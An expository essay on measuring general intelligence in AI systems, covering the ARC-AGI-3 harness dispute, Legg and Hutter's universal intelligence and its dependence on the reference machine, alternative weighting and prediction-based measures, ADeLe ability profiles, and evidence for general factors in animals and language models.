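A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning does not count as an action, so a system can think for any length of time before it moves.

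The designers accepted a game only if at least two out of ten people solved every level without having seen the game before. In this sense, humans can solve all the games, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness shows the model what has happened in the game and its visible replies from earlier turns. It discards the private reasoning behind those replies and drops the oldest turns once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. The prompt tells the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can leave notes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system for long conversations, which keeps the model's reasoning and replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

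In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* reports this score without naming the harness, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying the run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

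| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's results list Fable at 97.7%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, listed scores may come from either harness, but this one is presumably from the adapter because it is so far above 79%. If so, Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on one harness and trails it by about two on the other. That would be a real example of the middle reading, although a two-point gap near the top of the scale could easily be due to chance.

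Comparing scores across harnesses can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's earlier coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### Removing an obstacle or supplying part of the solution

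OpenAI argues that the Standard harness handicaps its models. They learn in training to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as a conversation continues, as they do in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Under the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its text output to a sixth. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that lets a model do the same seems fairer.

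ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. Choosing what to remember is arguably part of intelligence, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage under these conditions. A single harness also makes models from different companies easier to compare. François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, acknowledges that different settings raise "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

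The Foundation originally objected to harnesses because people can build solutions into them. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one on a version of one game. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. A harness that contains a strategy for particular games supplies part of the solution, but the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for these games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with it on games that the Foundation keeps private.

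GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning also suggest that the Standard harness gets in the way.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. A plausible explanation is that with no private reasoning, the model had to put its thoughts in its replies, while with low effort, some of them may have moved into the private reasoning and been lost.

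*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested the effect of lost memory more directly. In invented tasks, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, saw a fact early and needed it later to choose one of ten options. With the full history, it was right in all 200 trials. When the harness kept only recent turns, it was right in 15 of 200, no better than guessing. But if it could look the fact up again, it was right every time. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern. In ARC-AGI-3, a rule the model has worked out is not displayed anywhere, so once the harness drops it, the model has to work it out again.

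Lencevicius then changed the Standard harness into the Provider Adapter one step at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games.

| What the model had from earlier turns | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recent turns only, with an invitation to take notes (Standard) | 9.2 |
| A summary of old turns, with an invitation to take notes | 63.1 |
| A summary of old turns, with no invitation | 36.3 |
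| A summary and the model's reasoning, with no invitation (Provider Adapter) | 71.8 |

Replacing the dropped turns with a summary closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses, even though the model still lost its private reasoning. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the Standard harness drops old turns, and ARC Prize could change that in the same way for every company's models.

These figures are rough because each average covers one counted run of each of four games, and Lencevicius chose games where the published gap was large. Two runs of the same game with the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. The estimated benefit of keeping the reasoning also depends heavily on which of two runs of one game is counted. But the rise from 9 to 63 is large enough that lost memory probably caused much of the gap.

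Another harness, PRO-LONG, let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The people in the Foundation's tests had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### A test that could settle the dispute

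Part of the dispute is whether people can do what the Standard harness requires. Researchers could test this using Firestone's idea of giving people a machine's limitations. People would play the games in relays, with a new player taking over every few moves and seeing only the record that the Standard harness keeps, including any notes from earlier players. If the relay teams did almost as well as individuals, we could reasonably expect a capable model to manage with notes too. If they did much worse, the harness would be imposing a handicap that people don't normally face.

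A second experiment could test why the Provider Adapter helps. Each model would play new games with the Standard harness, with the Provider Adapter, and with a searchable, unsummarised record of everything it had seen and thought. If the searchable record restored most of the lost points, the adapter would mainly be removing an obstacle, because the record adds no ideas. If only the adapter's summaries worked, choosing what to keep would be an important part of the solution.

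The researchers could then swap the summaries, so that the strong model summarises the weak model's games and the weak model summarises the strong one's. If the weak model's score rose sharply with the strong model's summaries, the summariser would be supplying some of the intelligence. In the adapter, that would matter only if something other than the model being tested wrote the summaries, because a model that wrote its own would be supplying that intelligence itself.

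On current evidence, the adapter mostly removes an obstacle by giving the model access to its own earlier work. It contains no hints about the games. Lack of access to that work is a credible explanation for the earlier failure, because restoring the memory raised the score, as predicted.

### What the score measures

Every ARC-AGI-3 score, including both the 70.3% and the 100%, measures a model together with a harness. Van Duijn and colleagues define an AI agent built on a language model as the model plus its harness, and a model could not play the games without one. The Standard harness is simpler, but it still favors models that put their reasoning in their visible replies.

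Testers can still learn about the model by keeping the harness the same and changing only the model. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robots and other agents that use language to act. Success at a task depends on the whole system, so a robot that follows instructions better after an upgrade may just have better vision, with no better understanding of language. To credit one part, researchers need a comparison in which little else changes. Of the 105 papers reviewed, 81% included such a comparison for at least one claim about what language contributed.

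Even a careful comparison may not give a single figure for how much reasoning contributes to a score, because the contribution depends on the harness. Going from no reasoning to maximum reasoning added 27.5 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on the Standard harness, but only 1.9 on the Provider Adapter, where there was little room to improve.

The right unit to test depends on what people will use. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, observe that testing single drones may reveal little about what a swarm can do. Someone who needs the swarm to fight a fire should test the swarm, while someone choosing a replacement drone should test each candidate in the same swarm. Similarly, a company that will use GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's own memory settings should give more weight to the 100% result than to the 70.3% result. The reverse holds for a company whose software sends back only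 the model's visible replies.

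## Combining results from many environments into one number

Someone who plans to use an AI system for many kinds of work may want one score that covers all of them. To calculate it, they have to decide how much each environment counts, and this decision can determine which system scores highest.

Suppose two agents have the following scores in three environments.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Average with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
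|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

When the first environment counts most, A's average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and A leads. Reversing the weights puts B ahead. The agents tie in the second environment, so its weight doesn't affect their order. A scores 0.4 higher in the first environment and B scores 0.5 higher in the third, so A leads only if the first environment's weight is more than 1.25 times the third's.

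Equal weights are not neutral either. With them, B leads by 0.63 to 0.60. But if a tester split the first environment into two nearly identical ones and weighted all four equally, A would lead by 0.675 to 0.60.

One agent leads another under every set of positive weights only if it scores at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 would beat both A and B whatever the weights. If an agent does worse than its rival in one environment, a tester can rank it below that rival by putting nearly all the weight on that environment. Without weights, A and B have no order. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered a partial order, and *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* treats general intelligence as a partial order.

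### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to find weights that favour no particular species or culture. For them, an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach goals across many different environments, and they turn this idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything it has observed so far.
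- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards determine the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a simple theoretical computer called the reference machine.
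- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Nothing in the sequence rules out 58, yet 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

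The sensible choice can fail in a particular environment. In one example, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says yes. After twelve rounds, the intelligent answer is obviously yes, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Adding up results over many environments keeps this kind of luck from deciding the score.

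The formula gives a low score to narrow systems. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. A basic program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the senses.

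Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the formula as only a theoretical definition that can't be used directly to evaluate real agents. Testers could instead try agents on a random sample of environments, but *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that most environments would not separate good agents from bad ones, because all the agents would get the same score or get stuck after a few steps.

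Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe a more practical design. It uses only environments that distinguish between agents, starts with very simple ones, and adjusts their complexity and speed to how well the agent is doing. The score reflects how far the agent gets rather than its average over all environments. In an early prototype, which lacked the adjustment, people and standard learning algorithms did the same exercises through different interfaces. People did not clearly outperform the algorithms, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly.

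Their conclusion is reasonable, since the patterns in the prototype were simple and nothing in it required social skill. But it means they judged the test by a ranking they already accepted. If researchers reject any set of environments in which people fail to beat simple algorithms, they are using human judgement to help choose the niche.

Legg and Hutter's formula also requires someone to specify the rewards from outside, as McCane (2026) notes in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*. McCane proposes deriving the rewards from the environment itself, but this still requires choosing a measure of resources, such as program length.

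### How the reference machine changes the ranking

An environment that takes 5 bits to describe on one reference machine might take 20 on another, which would reduce its weight from 1/32 to about one in a million.

Such changes are limited, because any reference machine can run a program that imitates another. Switching machines can therefore add no more bits to an environment's complexity than that program contains. This limit is the same for all environments. A change within it matters little for very long descriptions, but it can matter a great deal for a ranking. Suppose the weights of 0.6 and 0.1 for the first and third environments came from program lengths. If a new machine made the first program 3 bits longer and the third 3 bits shorter, the ratio of the first weight to the third would fall by a factor of 64, from 6 to about 0.09, and B would overtake A.

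Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without a restriction like this, the effect can be almost as large as the scale allows.

Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. It is impossible to build, because it would have to do calculations that no computer can do. Leike and Hutter show how a different machine can make it look stupid:

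1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Describe an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action, and the maximum reward forever after any other.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight and shares the remaining 1% among all the others.

AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. A tester can push AIXI's score as close to zero as they like by using a percentage closer to 100.

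A similar trick can give any policy that a computer could follow, even doing nothing, a score close to the highest available. The tester gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but stops all rewards as soon as the agent deviates from it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

That conclusion is too strong for practical purposes, because the machines in the proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The proofs show how bad the worst case is, but not how much the ranking would vary among ordinary, simple machines. Researchers could test this by ranking the same agents with several such machines. If the order hardly changed, the choice of machine would matter little for those agents.

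However, nobody has found a principled way to pick one machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the machine with the fewest internal states. Another option is to allow only machines that a short program can translate into a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter also describe an attempt to find the most natural machine by calculating how easily different machines can imitate one another. It failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

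Leike and Hutter also prove that if every environment a computer could simulate is included, no agent outscores another under every weighting of them. This is because whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. The middle reading of niche-relativity, that no single ranking holds across all niches, is therefore true of this idealised set. But the proof relies on environments that reward an arbitrary action forever, and few people would care how a real system performs in them.

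### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. According to the theorem, if all possible problems count equally, every method has the same average performance, so a method that does better than guessing on some problems must do worse on others.

For example, there are eight possible sequences of three digits if each digit is 0 or 1. Given the first two digits, one method predicts that the third will repeat the second, and another predicts that it will differ. After 0 and 0, the third digit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in the other, so each method is right once. The same is true for every other pair of first digits, so both methods get four of the eight sequences right, and no other method could do better.

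But suppose the digits record whether it is raining each minute, and the weather changes in only 10% of minutes. Predicting a repeat is then right 90% of the time, while predicting a change is right 10% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply here because the sequences are not equally likely.

Real environments, like the weather, have much more pattern than most possible sequences of events. Objects usually stay where someone left them, and food that was safe yesterday is usually safe today. If all long sequences of events were equally likely, the one that occurred would almost certainly have no pattern, and no animal would gain anything from learning. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight.

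This reply refutes the claim that the theorem rules out general intelligence in the broad sense. One learner can do better than another across a very wide range of environments if the environments share patterns that it can exploit. But the reply requires dropping equal weights, so anyone who makes it must accept that an agent's rank depends on which environments count and how much. Even among environments with patterns, A might be better at patterns in time and B at patterns in space, and we could not tell which ranks higher just from the fact that the theorem doesn't apply.

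### Weighting by relevant environments

If some choice of weights is unavoidable, one option is to base it on where people will use the system. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines pragmatic general intelligence as an agent's expected performance when someone draws environments from one chosen probability distribution and goals from another. In the simplest case,

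score = Σ (probability of the environment) × (probability of the goal) × (performance), added up over all pairs.

A company could estimate these probabilities from its own records. If 60% of its work resembles the first environment in the example, 30% the second and 10% the third, it should choose A. A company with the opposite mix should choose B.

Goertzel also offers a version that accounts for how much computing the agent uses to reach each goal. If one system scores 0.8 with four units of computing and another scores 0.6 with two, the first gets 0.2 per unit and the second 0.3, so the second is more efficient. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition, reasoning that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Goertzel's version is more useful to someone who has to pay for the computing, although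 dividing by the amount of computing can also favour a system that uses little of it but is too inaccurate for the job.

In Goertzel's measure, the two distributions explicitly define the niche. The score predicts average performance on new tasks if they come from the same distributions as the test tasks. It does not predict success on any one task, and it may be badly wrong if the mix of work changes. A company would need the three separate scores to recalculate the 0.75 for a new mix.

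### Measuring predictions instead of rewards

Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, objects to measuring intelligence by rewards. Suppose two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A measure based on rewards would rate the stronger one as more intelligent. Gamez proposes instead measuring how well each agent predicts what will happen.

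Combining results requires deciding what the predictions are about. A person, a dog and a simple robot in the same room receive different information. The dog smells things the person cannot, and the robot may detect only the distance to nearby objects. Testing the person on those smells or the dog on colours it can't see would be unfair, so Gamez compares each agent's predictions with its own later internal states. In effect, this tests each agent within its umwelt, the world as it perceives it.

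Each prediction gives probabilities to the possible outcomes. The measure compares these with the actual probabilities and gives a match between 0 and 1. If an agent expects two outcomes equally and one of them is in fact certain, the match is about 0.46. Adding up the matches, and adjusting for how complex the predictions are, gives the agent's score in one environment. The total across environments is

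total = [K(all environments together) / sum of K(each environment)] × sum of the scores,

where K is again the length of the shortest description, which in practice Gamez estimates with file-compression software. The fraction is meant to prevent double counting. Suppose an agent scores 10 in each of two environments. If they are almost identical, describing both takes hardly more space than describing one, so the fraction is about a half and the total is 10. If they have nothing in common, the fraction is close to 1 and the total is 20. But the fraction would not solve the problem of the tester who split one environment into two, because it would reduce both agents' totals by the same proportion and A would still overtake B.

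The choice of niche affects the total through the list of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence*, from January 2026, objects that nobody can list every environment, and Gamez accepts that a score is always relative to the environments in which someone has measured it. An agent's total can rise just because a tester adds an environment, so two totals are comparable only if their lists of environments are too. Deciding which of a system's internal states count as predictions also requires judgement. A program could fill its memory with counters that go up by one each second, predict them perfectly and get a high score in every environment. Gamez suggests giving less weight to states that have little connection with the outside world.

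The measure also separates intelligence from its use, which some people will find odd. *On the universal definition of intelligence* gives the example of two people who both predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. On this measure they are equally intelligent, because their predictions are equally good. The essay therefore proposes also counting the ability to benefit from predictions, but this again raises the question of what counts as a benefit.

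Gamez (2025), in *P*, presents a newer version, intended to put humans, animals and AI systems on one scale where a score of 20 would mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 10. The experiments so far, with one agent in a virtual maze and another that predicts sequences of data, show that the calculation is feasible for small systems. They do not establish that a high total in one set of environments predicts good results in another, and the formula does not guarantee it.

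### Learning efficiency

A high score may reflect what a system's designers built into it more than its own intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention a small program from 2003 that did fairly well on many IQ tests, though nobody would call it intelligent. In 2019 Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, addressed this problem by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

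Suppose two systems both win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. Chollet's definition counts the first as more intelligent, provided that it did not start with more relevant knowledge. If its designers had programmed in a good strategy, its needing only 20 games would be very little evidence of intelligence.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that children often learn faster than adults, so the definition would make people less intelligent as they grow up. A supporter could accept that children learn some things more efficiently and distinguish this from adults' greater skill. The essay also argues that AI systems would far outrank people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of facts in a short time. That conclusion depends on measuring efficiency by time. If efficiency is measured by the number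 of examples needed to learn a skill, people could outrank AI systems.

A better objection in the essay is that learning curves can cross. Suppose one student reaches 90% accuracy after 10 hours and 95% after 100, while another needs 30 hours to reach 90% but only 40 to reach 95%. The first is the more efficient learner in a niche where 90% is good enough, and the second in a niche that requires 95%.

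Choosing the range of tasks, the unit of practice and the estimate of what each system already knew also involves choosing a niche. Prior knowledge is especially hard to estimate for a language model trained on much of the internet. Chollet accepts that the range of tasks has to be limited and argues that tests of AI should aim at "a specifically human-like form of intelligence".

This measure at least concerns how quickly a system can learn new tasks. It should predict learning speed on tasks similar to those in the test, but not how well a system will do on its first attempt. Researchers could check this prediction by ranking systems on half of a varied set of tasks and seeing whether the order holds on the other half. They would also have to keep the harness the same, since changing it can alter scores as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

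### Separating capability from generality

An average can hide whether a system is reliable on easy tasks or succeeds unpredictably on tasks of all kinds. A measure proposed in 2021 therefore gives each system two numbers, one for capability and one for generality.

Suppose testers rate tasks from 0 to 10 for difficulty, with the same number of tasks at every level. One system solves all the tasks up to level 5 and none above it, while another solves half of the tasks at every level. Both average 50%. Plotting the share of tasks solved against difficulty gives a curve, and capability is the area under it. That area is 5 for both systems.

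Generality depends on how far a system's successes spread into difficult tasks while it still fails at easier ones:

spread = √[capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability)]

generality = 1 / spread.

The tasks that the first system solves have an average difficulty of 2.5, so its spread is √[5 × (5 − 5)] = 0 and its generality is infinite. For the second system, the average is 5, the spread is √[5 × (10 − 5)] = 5, and the generality is 0.2. A system that solves every easy task and nothing else can be very general but not very capable. Researchers can calculate these numbers for a single system, but they need scores from many systems to extract a general factor.

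The choice of niche affects the combined number through the set of tasks and the scale of difficulty. GPT-4, for example, was far better at decoding messages with a letter shift of three than with a shift of two. If testers rate the two shifts as equally difficult because they require the same number of steps, GPT-4 looks erratic. If they rate rarer shifts, such as two, as harder, it looks more general. A scale based on what most people find difficult would likewise make a pocket calculator look erratic, since it can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't count the chairs in a room.

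When a system's generality is high, its capability is a good predictor of which new tasks it can solve, because it will solve nearly every task below a certain difficulty. Testers can make this prediction only if they can rate a new task's difficulty before the system tries it. Capability is a poor predictor of success on any particular task when generality is low, but users can at least tell from the low generality that they shouldn't rely on the capability measure.

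### Profiles of what tasks demand

A single difficulty scale can't show why a task is difficult. One question may require a long calculation and another an obscure fact about chemistry. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) instead uses 18 scales, for abilities such as attention, reasoning with quantities and knowledge of different sciences. The ADeLe Team describe a three-step process.

1. Rate how much of each ability every question requires, using written descriptions of the levels.
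2. Give the questions to a model and find out how its success changes as each demand rises. This produces the model's profile.
3. Rate the questions in a new task and compare their demands with the profile to predict which ones the model will get right.

Suppose a model usually succeeds on questions up to level 4 in quantitative reasoning, but only up to level 2 in chemistry knowledge. It will probably fail a question that requires level 3 in both, and we can see from its profile that the reason is chemistry. We could not see this from a total score of 65%.

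The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. The team compared the abilities 14 benchmarks were supposed to test with those their questions actually tested. The best match was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. For nine benchmarks, including question sets from the SAT and LSAT admission tests, the match was zero. These figures depend on the team's scales and on how they interpreted the designers' claims, but they give good reason to doubt that a benchmark's name describes its contents.

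ADeLe's predictions have been tested more directly than those of the other measures. The team built profiles for 15 language models and used them to predict whether each would answer individual questions correctly. They report accuracy as the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1.

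| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The predictions were only slightly less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, scoring between 0.73 and 0.85 for all 15 models. This is good evidence that the profiles carry over from one task to another. But these scores measure only whether the predictions rank the questions correctly. A method could rank them perfectly and still overestimate how many the model will get right, so a company that wants a failure rate also needs to check the predicted percentages against real results.

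ADeLe's niche depends on its 18 abilities, the descriptions of their levels and the conditions in which the models answered. The team argue that the initial list of abilities matters less than it might seem, as long as researchers check how well it predicts performance and keep the scales that help. That is a sensible standard, since a bad list would produce bad predictions. But the tests used benchmark questions, and a long project with tools may depend on abilities that the list omits or on how much information the harness stores. The tested models are also old. The team developed this version in early 2025 and say that much more powerful models and agents require new versions.

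Users of a profile still need weights, but they can choose their own and apply them to work they have not tested. Suppose one model's profile predicts 90% success at summarising medical notes and 40% at calculating doses, and a second model's predicts 80% and 70%. A clinic whose work is nine-tenths summaries and one-tenth dose calculations can expect an overall success rate of 85% from the first model and 79% from the second. A ward that needs equal amounts of both can expect 65% and 75%, so it should prefer the second model. Either workplace could also set a minimum for dose calculations and reject any model below it, regardless of its average.

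## Evidence for a general ability across tasks

The more closely results in different environments agree, the less the choice of weights matters. If a system that does well at one kind of work usually does well at others, most sets of weights will rank systems in much the same order. Researchers have found such agreement among animals, and stronger agreement among AI models. This is the best evidence against the strong reading of niche-relativity, which holds that general intelligence does not exist. It cannot refute the middle reading, but it could show that reversals in ranking are rare.

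### How to extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table with a row for each animal or AI model and a column for each test. They put the columns on the same scale and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. If every correlation is positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, g, explained it.

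A method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the differences between rows. This sum is the first component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, then

share of variance explained = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K.

If five tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, the first principal component explains 60% of the total variance. If the five tests are unrelated, it still explains 20%, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. Two tests that correlate at only 0.2 also give 60%, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

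Factor analysis is a related method that first sets aside the variance peculiar to each test. Its percentages often refer only to the variance that tests share, so they cannot be compared with percentages of the total variance. Researchers usually decide how many factors are real by comparing the results with those from a same-sized table of random numbers.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a general factor describes a group, not its individual members. Suppose three models solve 2%, 4% and 6% of the problems on every test. One factor explains all the differences between them, even though all three fail most problems. If all three solved every problem, they would not differ, so there would be no factor. Evidence of a general factor is therefore separate from evidence that any system has a broad range of abilities.

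Biologists write g for a general factor among individuals of one species and G for a general factor among species. Either can exist without the other. For example, within each of two species, the individuals that are best at remembering places might also be best at judging quantities, even though one species is better at remembering places and the other at judging quantities. AI models don't fit either case neatly because they are separate designs, as species are, but developers build each one to improve on the last.

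### General factors in animals

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for both kinds of factor. It reports that g typically explains about 40% of the variance in test scores in people and 30% to 40% in mice. The standard mouse tests cover fear learning, avoidance, maze running, telling odours apart and finding a way through water. The table lists some of the studies reviewed.

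| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% |
| Mice | 60 | 6, plus 3 control tests | 19% (no general factor) |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% |
| Border collies | 68 | 6 | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | 44% |
| Bowerbirds | 21 | 6 | 27.5% |

The evidence from mice is the most convincing because researchers tested other explanations. In one experiment, g had little to do with fear, strength or sharp senses. Mice with a higher g also explored more, so researchers tested whether exploring raised g by giving young mice a lot of experience of new places. The mice explored more, but their g did not change. Training working memory did raise g. Mice with a higher g also did better on two kinds of reasoning task outside the standard tests. This kind of transfer is hard to reconcile with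 the strong reading.

The results for chimpanzees conflict. One analysis of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, using 15 tasks, found no single general factor (g) in either group. A later study gave 99 chimpanzees 13 of the same tasks and did find one, and about half of the variation in it was heritable. Since the first analysis found no g even in children, the tasks or the statistics may explain its result. Some of the tasks were social, which human intelligence tests usually leave out, and nearly everyone scored about the same on others.

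Small samples seriously weaken the bird studies. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes a first component that explains more than 30% of the variance as a typical sign of a general factor. But with only 16 birds, six unrelated tests would give a first component explaining about a third of the variance by chance, so the robins' 34% is weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if all six tests contributed in the same direction, which happens by chance only about once in 32 times. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that the correlations behind such claims are often weak. In each of three earlier studies, between 6 and 12 of the 15 pairs of tests had correlations below 0.25.

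Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) reanalysed this literature in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* and warned that methods which reduce many scores to a few dimensions can mislead when researchers misapply them. They recommended models that retain the separate abilities, which in one case revealed genetic links that a single factor would have hidden. Later work, including *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024), has added to the positive results.

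The factor is stronger among primate species. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 primate groups on nine kinds of laboratory test, in which a single G correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. Another analysis counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use, innovation and deception, in 62 species. G explained 65% of the variance and rose with brain size. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) used similar counts for 69 species and found that species differed most on the abilities most closely tied to G.

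Counts of reports may be biased, because species that scientists watch often will have more reports of every kind. The rankings from reports agreed with those from laboratory tests, which makes this bias less worrying. Together, the two sets of rankings are some of the best evidence against Macphail's hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence.

Some comparisons don't fit this pattern. *A Modular Mind?* cites experiments in which a general factor could not explain the differences between long-tailed macaques and olive baboons. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children did equally well on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better on social tasks. A single G would not predict that gap, but it would follow from Oudeyer's view that the human niche consists largely of other people.

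### General factors in AI models

General factors are usually much larger among language models than among individual animals. Ilić and Gignac (2023) reported an early example in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026) in *One Capability or Many?* reported more recent ones.

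| Study | Models | Tests | Total variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The second and fourth rows are not independent, because both studies took their scores from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. Zhu also counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries. Keeping only one entry per model strengthened the factor, so these near-duplicates did not create it.

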